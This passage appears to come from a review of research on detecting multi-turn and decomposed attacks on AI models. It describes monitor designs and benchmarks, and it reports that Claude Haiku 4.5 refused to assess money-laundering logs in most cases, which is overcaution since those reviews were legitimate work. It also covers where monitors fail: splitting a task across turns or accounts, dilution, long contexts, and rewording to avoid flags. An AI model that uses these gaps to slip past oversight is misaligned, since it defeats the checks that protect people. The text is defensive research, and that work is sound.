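Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn attacks and 800 benign conversations. It had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, compared with 55% and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. DeepContext's figures imply about 28 false alarms, or a false-positive rate of around 3.5%. It flagged attacks after 4.2 turns on average, and the median attack had seven turns. It took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 317 for GPT-5 nano, though GPT-5 nano's time includes network delay.

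There are reasons to discount this result. The attacks came from collections made by people and programs trying to break safeguards, while the benign conversations came from four general-purpose datasets. A network can learn to tell such sources apart by their style. Some of the collections also supplied training data, although Albrethsen and colleagues excluded the test conversations from it. They work at Highflame, which is developing DeepContext.

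### Adding up signs of risk

DeepContext learns for itself what to remember. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, instead specify what a monitor should track. Their score for a conversation at turn $t$ is a weighted sum of three signals, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CRA}(t) = 0.35\,S_1(t) + 0.45\,S_2(t) + 0.20\,S_3(t).$$

CRA stands for conversational risk accumulation. $S_1$ measures drift, the distance between an embedding of the user's original aim and an embedding of a summary of where the conversation is now. $S_2$ measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive facts count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion. $S_3$ measures whether the assistant's refusals have become rarer over the last six turns.

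$S_2$ resembles the ledger of capabilities, but it records facts about people and places instead of parts of a project. A sum like this also lets a reviewer see which signal raised the score.

To test it, Mishra and colleagues generated 600 harmful conversations and paired them with 600 benign ones on the same topics. They gave every conversation eight user turns so that length would not reveal which ones were harmful. In an older dataset, CoSafe, a program could perfectly distinguish gradual attacks from direct ones by counting turns, because every gradual attack has three user turns and every direct attack has one.

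The weighted sum did little better than chance on the 240 conversations held back for testing, with an AUC of 0.598. It flagged two-thirds of the benign conversations at a threshold chosen to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

The monitor performed worst on conversations that collected facts about a person, with an AUC of 0.159. Benign users asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software recognised more names and places in those conversations than in the harmful ones, which concerned fictional people. The monitor could count disclosures but could not identify which ones mattered. The refusal signal, which relied on a list of keywords, also had problems and agreed with the guard model Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 sampled turns.

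A small trained network did better than the fixed weights. Given the same three signals and a few others, such as the length of each reply, it had an AUC of 0.993 and a false-positive rate of 0.8%. GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, read the transcripts with no special training and separated harmful from benign conversations perfectly. This result weakens the case for the signals and suggests that the test was easy for any model that could read the text.

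The trained network was much weaker on kinds of attack absent from its training data. Mishra and colleagues extended the benchmark to five kinds, trained a version of the network on four, and tested it on the fifth. The average AUC was 0.647. In another test, a network trained only on synthetic conversations did better, with an AUC of 0.919 on conversations from human users and testers, but the harmful and benign conversations again came from different collections.

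### Assistants that consider intent before answering

The monitors described so far are separate from the assistant. An assistant can also assess the user's purpose on its own and adjust what it says, rather than simply answering or refusing.

*TRACE* instructs a model to give the strongest benign and harmful readings of a conversation. Before each reply, the model lists any signs of manipulation from a set of 11, scores how plausible each reading is, and rates the conversation's overall risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives a limited answer at 3, and declines at 4 or 5. For example, if a user asks about ticket security features late in a doubtful conversation, the model might explain how to check a ticket but not how the printer makes the hologram.

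The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this, using 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 benign ones and 600 on topics that sound dangerous but are not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example assessments. Seven attack methods succeeded against the trained model 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% against the unprotected model and 31.4% against the best competing defence. The trained model still answered 93.3% of harmless test questions on sensitive subjects.

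These attacks are attempts to get an answer that is harmful in itself. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about decompositions in which every answer is innocuous, even though "task-splitting" is one of the 11 signs the model checks for.

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, leave the assistant's own training alone and add a separate component to guide it. The assistant first writes several guesses about what the user wants. A trained scorer, called a critic, rates the guesses, and the system picks one at random, favouring those with high ratings. The assistant then drafts several replies with that guess in mind, and another critic helps choose among them. In symbols, the chance of giving reply $a$ after conversation $s$ is

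$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_z \pi^R(a \mid s, z)\,\pi^I(z \mid s),$$

where $z$ is a guess about the user's intent, $\pi^I$ is the probability of choosing that guess, and $\pi^R$ is the probability of the reply given the guess.

The critic estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go if the assistant acts on a guess, with rewards for helping benign users and for staying safe with everyone. A guess can get a high rating because it is safe to act on, even if it is probably wrong. So $\pi^I$ is not the probability that a guess is true, even though the calculation looks like an average over a posterior distribution. Choosing a reply this way may be sensible, but an operator should not use the chosen guess as evidence about a particular user.

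Belaire and colleagues tested the method against language models playing users who started with vague questions and escalated. With GPT-5.4-mini writing the text and a much smaller model supplying the critics, the system resisted 75.5% of attacks built from a set of medical questions, up from 45.9% for GPT-5.4-mini alone. Letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer without the critics raised the figure only to 50.0%. Adding the critics lowered the share of benign requests completed from 99.0% to 96.2%. On a more general set of attacks, the system resisted 71.3%, up from 48.3%, with no loss on benign requests.

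### The Oxford benchmark

The figures for these designs come from different tests, so they are weak evidence of which design is best. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran 17 monitor configurations on the same set of about 6,200 recorded conversations, each between a user and an agent that can operate tools such as email and a web browser.

The set has four parts. The first contains 1,165 conversations for testing decomposition, of which 582 are harmful. The second contains another 582 in which harmless requests interrupt the harmful ones. The third contains 1,644 that end with the assistant refusing. The fourth contains 2,828 that concern prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, instead of from the user.

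The decomposition conversations started from DecomposedHarm, an existing dataset of harmful goals that its creators rewrote as sequences of three to thirteen requests, along with similarly structured ordinary tasks. DecomposedHarm contains only the user's messages, so Gemma 4 26B-A4B generated the assistant's messages and simulated the tool results.

The table gives results for five monitors on the harmful decompositions, including those with interruptions. All five monitors used Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The recall and timing figures are for a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

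| Monitor | What it reads | AUC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | Assistant's latest message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Purpose | Whole conversation | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Action | Whole conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quote | Passages from the whole conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Hypothesis | User's messages and tool results | 0.960 | 92.7% | 20.1% |

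The purpose monitor, which reads the conversation history, had a higher AUC than the single-message monitor on all nine models that ran both, by between 0.033 and 0.089. The small Qwen3.5 2B improved from 0.863 to 0.941, slightly above the AUC of the much more capable GPT-5.6 Luna reading single messages.

Albrethsen and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. None of the four language models they tested did better with the whole conversation than with the last five turns, and GPT-5 nano did worse, with its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) falling from 0.65 to 0.58. The researchers think harmless early messages dilute the signs of an attack. But five turns is already a fair amount of context, and an attack that escalates will usually look worst near its end. A five-turn window would miss the ticket forger's question about security features if it had come twenty turns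 earlier.

Many of the steps in these conversations evidently do not look innocent by themselves, because the single-message monitor reached an AUC of 0.904. If every step did look innocent, its AUC should be close to 0.5. In one conversation, the agent logs in to a company's staff website with a stolen password. By contrast, guard models labelled about 97% of the subtasks in DecompBench as benign. The Oxford benchmark therefore contains a good deal of ordinary misuse spread over several steps, and its results may overstate how well monitors would detect decompositions whose parts are all common requests.

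Some monitors had no threshold that kept false positives below 10%. Four of the 14 prompts tested on Gemma failed this way because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of benign conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were too coarse for a good threshold, because it gave a single whole number each time, while most of the other models gave an average of five scores. For Haiku, a threshold of 9 flagged too many benign conversations and a threshold of 10 caught only 55% of harmful ones, even though the AUC was about 0.945.

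### Flagging at the right time

The table's last column measures whether a monitor's first flag comes when it would be most useful. Most tests give credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation, even after the harm has occurred. Pramod and colleagues instead define a harm window, $W = [E, O_{\text{exec}}]$. It opens at $E$, the first message in which the agent commits to doing something harmful in itself, and closes at $O_{\text{exec}}$, the action that achieves the user's overall goal.

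One of their conversations has 72 messages, numbered from 0. At message 14 the agent drafts an email that would trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords, and at message 25 it commits to sending the email. At message 67 it says it will mail the company's financial data to an outsider, and at message 68 it does. The harm window runs from message 25 to message 68. It excludes the draft at message 14 because an unsent draft has harmed nobody. A flag at message 1 would be too early to be justified, and one at message 71 would be too late to help.

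If $t^*$ is the position of the first flag, or infinity if there is none, the best monitor $M$ and threshold $\theta$ are those that solve

$$\max_{M,\theta} P(t^* \in W \mid \text{harmful}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(t^* < \infty \mid \text{benign}) \le 0.1.$$

The monitors look much worse by this measure. Most had a recall of 78% to 96%, but their first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of harmful conversations. Among prompts with a usable threshold, the lowest share inside the window was 6%. Almost all the misplaced flags came too early. The first flag came too late in at most 3% of harmful conversations.

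Even these figures are generous, since Pramod and colleagues chose each threshold using the same benign conversations on which they measured false positives. When they set thresholds on a separate sample, the share of flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The action monitor's share dropped to 26%, below the single-message monitor's 33%. When they ran the single-message, purpose and action monitors on both decomposition and prompt injection with a stricter 2% limit on false positives, five of the six combinations had no usable threshold.

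How much early flags matter depends on what the operator wants. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were raised during preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or looking for someone's login details. Two were raised on steps that were already harmful but were probably labeled a little late. Only one had no basis in the conversation. An operator trying to work out what a user is up to would want most of these flags, because they came before any damage and were right about the purpose. They are mistakes only if a flag must mean that the agent is currently doing something harmful.

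The purpose monitor's low score of 16.6% is also partly due to timing. It gives a score after every message, so it often flags the user's request one message before the agent agrees to it, which is before the window opens. When Pramod and colleagues counted only its scores on the assistant's messages, the figure rose to 41.0%, almost the same as the action monitor's.

### When the assistant refuses

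The Oxford benchmark also tests how monitors respond when the assistant declines. Pramod and colleagues took 548 harmful conversations and made three shortened copies of each, which they call refusal twins. Each twin matches the original until the assistant refuses, where it ends. The assistant refuses at the first harmful step in one twin, at the step that would achieve the overall goal in another, and usually at a random point between the two in the third.

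On most models, monitors that judge the assistant's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the twins that refuse at the first harmful step, although the operator's limit for benign conversations was 10%. Almost all of these flags came during the preparation, before the assistant had a chance to refuse.

The purpose monitor flagged 82% to 99% of the same twins on nearly every model, and on most models it scored the refusal at 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10. When an assistant refuses to continue because the requests look like fraud, the monitor apparently treats the refusal as confirmation. This could be unfair to honest users, because wrongly refusing the school-play volunteer might make the volunteer look more suspicious for the rest of the conversation.

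Pramod and colleagues count flags on these twins as false positives, since the agent does nothing harmful and flagging them wastes a reviewer's time. But the user has the same purpose in the twin as in the original, so a monitor meant to infer purpose should score both highly. An operator deciding what to do about the account would want to know that purpose. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the harmful request gives such a monitor grounds for suspicion. The high flag rates show that an operator cannot use a single flag to decide both whether to stop the agent and whether to look into the user.

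The same difference appears with prompt injection. Every conversation in that part of the benchmark contains a malicious instruction, and in the benign ones the assistant ignores it. The purpose monitor on Gemma had an AUC of 0.521, about the same as guessing, because it reacted to the instruction whether or not the assistant followed it. The action monitor had an AUC of 0.985. An operator worried about both threats could run an action monitor to protect against injected instructions and a purpose monitor to assess users.

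### Interruptions and synthetic conversations

A user pursuing a harmful project may also make unrelated requests in the same conversation. For the 582 interrupted conversations, Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half. A typical sequence of seven harmful requests would therefore have about three harmless ones interspersed among them.

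The interruptions made little difference to monitors running on Gemma. Recall fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and AUC changed by at most 0.012. But the test was fairly easy, because most of the requests still belonged to the harmful project. The comparison may also have favoured the monitors, because the interruptions lengthened the harmful conversations to 42 messages on average while the benign ones still had about 28. A monitor that scores every message has more chances to reach its threshold in a longer conversation.

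Another limitation is that Gemma wrote all of the assistant's messages after Pramod and colleagues had given it the harmful goal. Its messages sometimes began advancing the goal before the user had asked for the crucial step, and their wording could have given the monitors a clue that they would not get in real use. To check, the researchers regenerated 50 harmful conversations without giving Gemma the goal. After eight messages, the purpose monitor's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.885 when Gemma had the goal, so this clue probably does not explain the monitor's success.

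The positions of the harm windows are less certain. Claude Opus 5 labelled where each one opened. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same conversations, and the two models chose the same message in 27. Most of their disagreements were over whether an action was harmful at all.

Claude also found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful decompositions. Pramod and colleagues left these out of the recall and timing figures because they have no harm window. Some may be poor examples. Others may have a harmful aim but no harmful individual step, and this is when an operator most needs a monitor that can infer purpose.

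The recordings are also fixed, so a user in them cannot react to a refusal or a warning. In a small trial, Gemma had up to five attempts to reword parts of each recorded conversation so that a monitor would not flag it, and it succeeded with at most 5 of 40 conversations against any one monitor. Gemma could not change what the user asked for or what the agent did, but a real user could change both.

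The choice of benign conversations matters even more for telling a forger from an event organiser. Those in the Oxford benchmark are ordinary tasks with several steps. Some open with nearly the same request as a harmful conversation, but that is a much weaker test than a set of matched benign requests. Mishra and colleagues generated pairs that share a topic, which is a closer match, but GPT-4o-mini told them apart without error. A monitor with an AUC of 0.960 against ordinary tasks could score much lower against people like the school-play volunteer.

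## Combining one account's separate conversations

A monitor can connect ticket questions asked in separate chats only if the user keeps the same account and the chats are stored, which reduces privacy. The stored history is also hard to analyze because it is much longer than one conversation and mostly irrelevant to any one project. A user with 400 chats of 5,000 tokens each has a history of 2 million tokens, twice as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 can read at once.

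Even a history that fits in a model's context window can be too long for the model to read reliably. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions by coding agents 2 to 30 times more often when the actions came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

Judging each conversation separately keeps the input short, but it misses requests that are concerning only in combination, and false alarms accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign conversations and its errors are independent, an honest user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once.

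An operator therefore has to reduce the history to something shorter before judging it. There are four main options.

| What the operator keeps | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The latest requests | Exact wording | Everything older |
| The most suspicious requests | Exact wording, however old | Requests that look ordinary by themselves |
| Summaries of every conversation | The gist of the whole history | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
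| A capability ledger | Which listed capabilities the user has obtained | Evidence of purpose, and anything not on the list |

### Recent requests and suspicious requests

A monitor that keeps only the latest requests is using a rolling window. Suppose the forger has sent 400 requests, with the four ticket questions scattered among them at random. A window of the last 100 requests contains one of the four on average. It contains none 31% of the time and all four only 0.4% of the time.

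A suspicion buffer keeps the requests that scored highest when a monitor judged each one alone. A buffer of 30 retains all four ticket questions only if each ranks in the top 30 of the 400 requests (the top 7.5%). If the scores of harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of equal width, a scorer with an AUC of 0.76 ranks about a third of harmful requests in that top 7.5%. The buffer would then hold about 1.3 of the four questions on average, compared with 0.3 for a window of the same size. It would hold all four only about 1% of the time.

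These figures get worse as the questions become more innocuous. If the ticket questions look no more suspicious than the user's other requests, the scorer's AUC is 0.5 and the buffer is a random sample of the history. A buffer is most useful when at least some of a project's requests look slightly suspicious by themselves.

### Testing a buffer on simulated users

Brown and colleagues tested a suspicion buffer on the difficult biology questions they had already split up to measure refusals. The questions come from their dataset, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. GPT-4.1 wrote candidate questions by taking questions from WMDP, an existing multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and making them more dangerous.

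The researchers started with 4,800 candidate questions and kept the 4,042 on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all gave the same answer. They used this agreement in place of checking that the answers were correct. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227 of those. The last filter kept questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions. The paper's appendix describes three rounds of generation with 7,500 candidates in total, so the starting number is uncertain, but on either count about 1% or fewer survived.

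For the detection tests, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B to split these questions into parts, which they labelled harmful. The benign requests were parts of ordinary WMDP questions, which Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet almost never refuse. Both groups concern sensitive technical subjects, so they are harder to tell apart than harmful requests and everyday chat. But the labels depend on whether models refuse the original question, not on the user's purpose, and a biology student could have sent requests from either group.

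Llama Guard 3 8B, a small guard model, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single split requests. On jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to overcome a model's refusal, its AUC was 0.71. Training it on a fifth of the data raised these figures to 0.76 and 0.89.

Brown and colleagues then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. A benign user's requests were all benign, while each request from a harmful user had a fixed probability of being harmful. The trained Llama Guard scored every request and kept the 30 with the highest scores. A judge model read those 30 together, in order of suspicion, and decided whether the user was harmful. If it decided so, the service would refuse the user's further requests.

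Reading the buffer raised AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the trained Llama Guard was the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when the judge was Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Connecting requests seems to take reasoning ability that a small guard model lacks. Both models are old, and a current one might do better with the same 30 requests, but no judge can use a request that the scorer has discarded.

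The simulation also differs from a real decomposition. Each harmful question has only a few parts, so a simulated user with dozens of harmful requests combined parts of several unrelated questions. The judge could succeed by detecting a general interest in dangerous biology, without inferring the purpose of any set of requests.

### What dilution does to precision

Whenever someone with a harmful project also uses the service for ordinary things, the irrelevant requests dilute the evidence of that project. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this dilution by making harmful requests rarer and setting each monitor's threshold to catch 90% of harmful cases.

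| Share of a harmful user's requests that are harmful | Precision, judging single requests | Precision, judging the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

Precision in the middle column falls mostly because the base rate of harmful requests falls. When one request in 400 is harmful, flagging requests at random would give a precision of 0.25%, so 0.4% is only slightly better than chance. The buffer avoids this fall partly because it evaluates users rather than individual requests, and harmful users do not become rarer when they send more harmless requests.

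Even so, more than four in five of the users flagged from the buffer were benign. The paper's "false positive rate" is this benign share of flagged cases, since it and precision always add up to 100%. At one harmful request in 400, catching 99% of harmful users instead of 90% lowered the buffer's precision only from 18.4% to 17.2%, which suggests that both thresholds were loose enough to flag many benign users. Brown and colleagues conclude that dilution can still raise false positives significantly for every classifier they tested.

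### When the whole history fits

Dilution can matter even when a user's whole history fits within the model's context limit. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 sets of conversations with workplace assistants, such as a customer-support agent. The sets averaged about 42,000 tokens and the longest had about 133,000, far below the model's limit of 1 million. The model judged each conversation alone, the whole set together, or a buffer of up to 50 messages.

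There were 26 attacks, 14 ordinary benign histories and 14 benign histories that superficially resembled attacks. Azarafrooz also made a second version of the attacks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 reworded many of the conversations that looked suspicious by themselves.

| What the model read | Original attacks flagged | Reworded attacks flagged | Ordinary benign histories flagged | Attack-like benign histories flagged |
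|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Whole history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Every original attack had at least one conversation that revealed it on its own, so those results are weak evidence about decomposition. The reworded attacks are more informative. In 12 of them, no single conversation looked harmful to the model, and it detected only five of those 12 after reading the whole history. In six others, the model flagged a conversation read alone but cleared the user after reading everything, apparently because the many routine-looking conversations made the suspicious one seem like a minor anomaly.

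The buffer did best on the reworded attacks, and how it chose messages probably matters more than its size. According to the paper, each attack history had 22 to 40 messages, so a 50-message buffer never had to drop one for lack of room. It left out messages that fitted the assistant's assigned role. The system built a statistical model of sentences that complied with the role and kept only messages that differed enough from that model. This makes sense for a customer-support agent, but a general-purpose chatbot has no comparably narrow role.

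With so few cases, the differences between the three approaches could be due to chance, as Azarafrooz acknowledges. The buffer also came with its own instructions to the model, which may explain some of its advantage. Azarafrooz works at Intrinsec AI, which publishes a monitoring plugin that selects messages in a similar way.

### Summarising the summaries

Summaries can cover an account's whole history, including messages that don't look suspicious on their own. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. It takes many requests to tell whether someone asking Claude to click a button on a website is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

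A model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any effects outside the conversation. The model then reads hundreds of summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. At 300 tokens each, 400 summaries would take up 120,000 tokens.

The report rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions. Staff use the ratings to choose which reports to read, and if they agree that something looks wrong, they check the cited interactions and a random sample of the others. The summariser's instructions describe known harms but also tell it to flag anything else overtly harmful. The summariser caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered.

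Anthropic staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to determine whether the interaction was harmful. Each rating covers a single interaction, so the ratings don't measure whether summaries keep details that matter only in combination. For example, "asked for help matching print colours" might be a fair summary of the forger's fifth request, but it leaves out whose ticket the user wanted to match.

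Sumers and colleagues say the reports on whole accounts were highly reliable, but they give no recall or false-positive rate. Recall would be hard to measure this way because staff looked at the underlying interactions only when a report seemed suspicious, so they would have missed a harmful account whose report looked innocuous.

OpenAI keeps much less. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use when a serious safety concern arises later. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time. They affect how ChatGPT answers, for instance by making it withhold details it would normally give.

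In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so we cannot tell how often the model still failed. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. A factual error in a note could affect an honest user's later conversations.

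The system covers only self-harm and harm to others, although OpenAI may extend it to areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Notes like these would probably not help with the four ticket questions alone, because nothing in those chats would prompt a note.

### Recording facts before judging them

A summariser that is looking for harm may describe innocent behaviour in suspicious terms, and the judge that reads the summary will repeat the mistake. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates describing the behaviour from judging it. One model call reads the full record and lists relevant facts in neutral language. Another sees only that list and rates how suspicious the behaviour is, from 1 to 5.

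They tested this on logs of AI agents making bank transfers, where the suspect was the agent, not the user. They mainly measured the gap between the average suspicion scores of malicious and benign logs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read full logs of more than 50,000 tokens, the gap was close to zero, and monitors sometimes rated the benign logs as more suspicious. Recording the facts first widened the gap to more than 1.5 points for most of the four kinds of violation.

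The kind most like decomposition was a large prohibited payment split into several smaller ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess these logs in 80% to 100% of cases, apparently mistaking the task for a request to help with money laundering. Neutral instructions stopped the refusals, but the resulting list of facts was sometimes so neutral that the judge did not recognise the pattern.

The comparison gave the two-step method an advantage, because Yang and colleagues wrote separate fact-finding instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only general instructions. An operator looking for an unknown purpose would not know which facts to ask for.

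A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), removed this advantage. A model recorded what happened in each log before anyone had chosen a rule to check. A second call then judged the record against a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. Gemma 4 12B did both jobs on 900 logs. Reading a short prose record was significantly more accurate than rereading the full log on four of eight sets of rules, and there was no significant difference on the other four.

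On rules that required combining several facts, a model using the prose record had an AUC of 0.777 on one benchmark, compared with 0.706 for the same model reading the full logs and 0.713 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. The form of the record mattered, since one with seven fixed sections scored 0.705. On another benchmark, where the rules involved counting orders and adding up payments, Gemma 4 31B did 0.080 better with the full logs.

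Reusable records would suit an operator who learns of a new kind of fraud and wants to check old accounts for it. Using a record to check one log against eight rules took about a fifth as many tokens as rereading the log for each rule, including the tokens used to write the record. For a single check, using a record took slightly more tokens than rereading. But the records worked poorly for rules about message content, which is most of the evidence in a chat history.

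### Adding up capabilities across conversations

A capability ledger keeps the least text of all. In *Magnet*, a model reads only the assistant's answers in each conversation and marks which capabilities they supplied, using a list written by experts. If $v_j$ is the row of yes-or-no marks for conversation $j$, the account's ledger after $n$ conversations is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \cdots \lor v_n,$$

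where $\lor$ means that an entry is "yes" if it was "yes" in any conversation. The monitor flags the account once the ledger contains a chosen fraction of the capabilities that some harmful project needs.

The researchers compared this with two alternatives on 336 simulated histories, using Gemini 3.5 Flash each time. The harmful histories concerned phishing or incendiary weapons.

| What the model judged | Precision | Recall |
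|---|---|---|
| Each conversation alone | 96.2% | 44.6% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% |
| Capability ledger | about 95% | 75.0% |

Combining conversations clearly helped, but the ledger did only slightly better than the 20 messages, with about five more detections if half the histories were harmful. The high precision is partly due to the benign cases, which came from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and from failed attacks. Few of those users would have needed the same capabilities as a phisher. A company that trains its staff to recognise phishing might need most of them.

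Adding benign conversations made little difference to any of the three monitors, unlike in Brown and colleagues' tests. This is probably because everyday chat rarely resembles phishing, so it did not take up any of the 20 places. In Brown and colleagues' tests, the benign requests were about sensitive science, just like the harmful ones. The effect of dilution therefore depends on what else the user asks about. A forger who otherwise asks about recipes would be easier to detect than one who also asks about running a print shop.

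Repetition can be a problem for a buffer because near-identical messages may fill most of it. In histories with heavy repetition, the 20-message monitor's recall fell unevenly from 59% to 43%, while the ledger's stayed between 62% and 73%. Merging similar messages, as Azarafrooz's buffer does when it is full, should reduce the problem.

The ledger's entries never expire, so over a long history it can fill up by coincidence. Suppose that each of an honest user's conversations has a 0.1% chance of supplying each of four capabilities, independently. After 10 conversations, only about one honest user in 100 million would have all four. After 400 conversations, 1.2% would, or about 12,000 per million, compared with the 100 forgers per million in the ticket example. An operator could delete old entries to prevent this, but the monitor would then miss projects that unfold slowly.

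## Finding related requests across different accounts

Using a capability ledger or a suspicion buffer requires knowing whose requests to combine. If the ticket forger asks each of the four questions from a different account, each account's ledger has one entry and none of the accounts looks like a forger's. Several people can also share one account. A monitor that can't rely on accounts has to identify which requests belong to the same project from the requests themselves before it can infer the project's purpose.

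This is difficult because requests from unrelated users can look related by coincidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a million users and that 1% of them ask each of the four ticket questions. Each question then has 10,000 askers, so there are $10{,}000^4 = 10^{16}$ ways to pick one asker of each. At most a few dozen of these combinations belong to forgers. A single ledger for the whole service would fill up almost immediately and give the operator no useful information.

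*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* points out that a monitor can group requests incorrectly in two ways. If it splits one project's requests among several groups, each group may contain too little to raise an alarm. If it merges requests from unrelated people, the combined requests can look like a harmful project that nobody is pursuing.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

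Researchers who study manipulation on social media also have to connect accounts that appear unrelated. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram, describes how they look for accounts that behave unexpectedly alike, for example by posting the same links or hashtags at nearly the same time. This works when a campaign repeats itself, but language models now make such surface similarities easy to avoid. The parts of a decomposed task have even less in common, because each part has a different function.

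Reused accounts can also help reveal coordination. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) studies fake ratings and looks for accounts that repeatedly take part where ratings are distorted. According to the paper, the method may fail against one-off attacks or disposable accounts.

That leaves the text of the requests. General-purpose embeddings place requests with similar meanings close together, so the forger's question about home printing ends up near questions from people printing photo albums and far from the question about resale sites. Liao and colleagues use their ticket example to make this point.

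### Training a model to match purposes

To solve this, they trained an embedding model to place questions from the same project close together. They started from MiniLM, a small general-purpose model with 22 million parameters, and named the result IntentAlign-MiniLM. For training, they used 1,548 projects from DecomposedHarm, the source of the Oxford benchmark's decomposition conversations. Half of the projects were harmful, and each had about six questions. The researchers added 600 more harmful projects and had Qwen3-8B reword each of the original questions three times.

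At each training step, the model receives two questions from each of $B = 256$ projects. If $x_i$ and $x_i'$ are the two questions from project $i$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{e^{s(x_i,\,x_i')/\tau}}{Z_i},$$

where $s$ measures how close two embeddings are and $\tau$ is a positive constant. $Z_i$ adds up the same exponential for the true pair and for 1,020 mismatched pairs, each of which combines a question from project $i$ with one from another project. The loss falls as the true pair moves together and the mismatched pairs move apart. Harmful and benign projects get the same treatment, so the model learns which questions go together but not which projects are harmful.

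When a new question arrives, the system retrieves the $K$ nearest questions from a bank of past traffic. A second model, the guard model, then reads the new question and its neighbours, states the task they most likely serve, and labels it harmful or benign. The guard model is instructed to answer "benign" if the questions have no coherent task in common, which gives some protection against false alarms when the retrieved questions come from unrelated people.

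Liao and colleagues tested retrieval on 2,005 questions from 334 projects that IntentAlign-MiniLM had not seen in training. Their main measure, Recall@10, is the share of the other questions from the same project that appear among a question's ten nearest neighbours. On reworded questions, IntentAlign-MiniLM scored 0.649. The best general-purpose model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, scored 0.588 despite being more than 25 times as large, and the original MiniLM scored 0.530. With the original wording, IntentAlign-MiniLM scored 0.766 and the best general-purpose model scored 0.719. Training for purpose therefore helps, but ordinary similarity already finds more of the related questions than the ticket example might suggest.

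The next table shows how often four guard models recognised harmful reworded questions when IntentAlign-MiniLM supplied the neighbours.

| Guard model | Recall, 1 neighbour | Recall, 3 neighbours | Recall, 5 neighbours | False-positive rate, 5 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5% | 66.0% | 76.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1% | 66.1% | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8% | 64.4% | 72.0% | 14.4% |
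| Qwen3-14B | 38.8% | 53.0% | 58.5% | 3.5% |

More neighbours raised recall for every guard model. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, had the fewest false alarms but also missed the most harmful questions.

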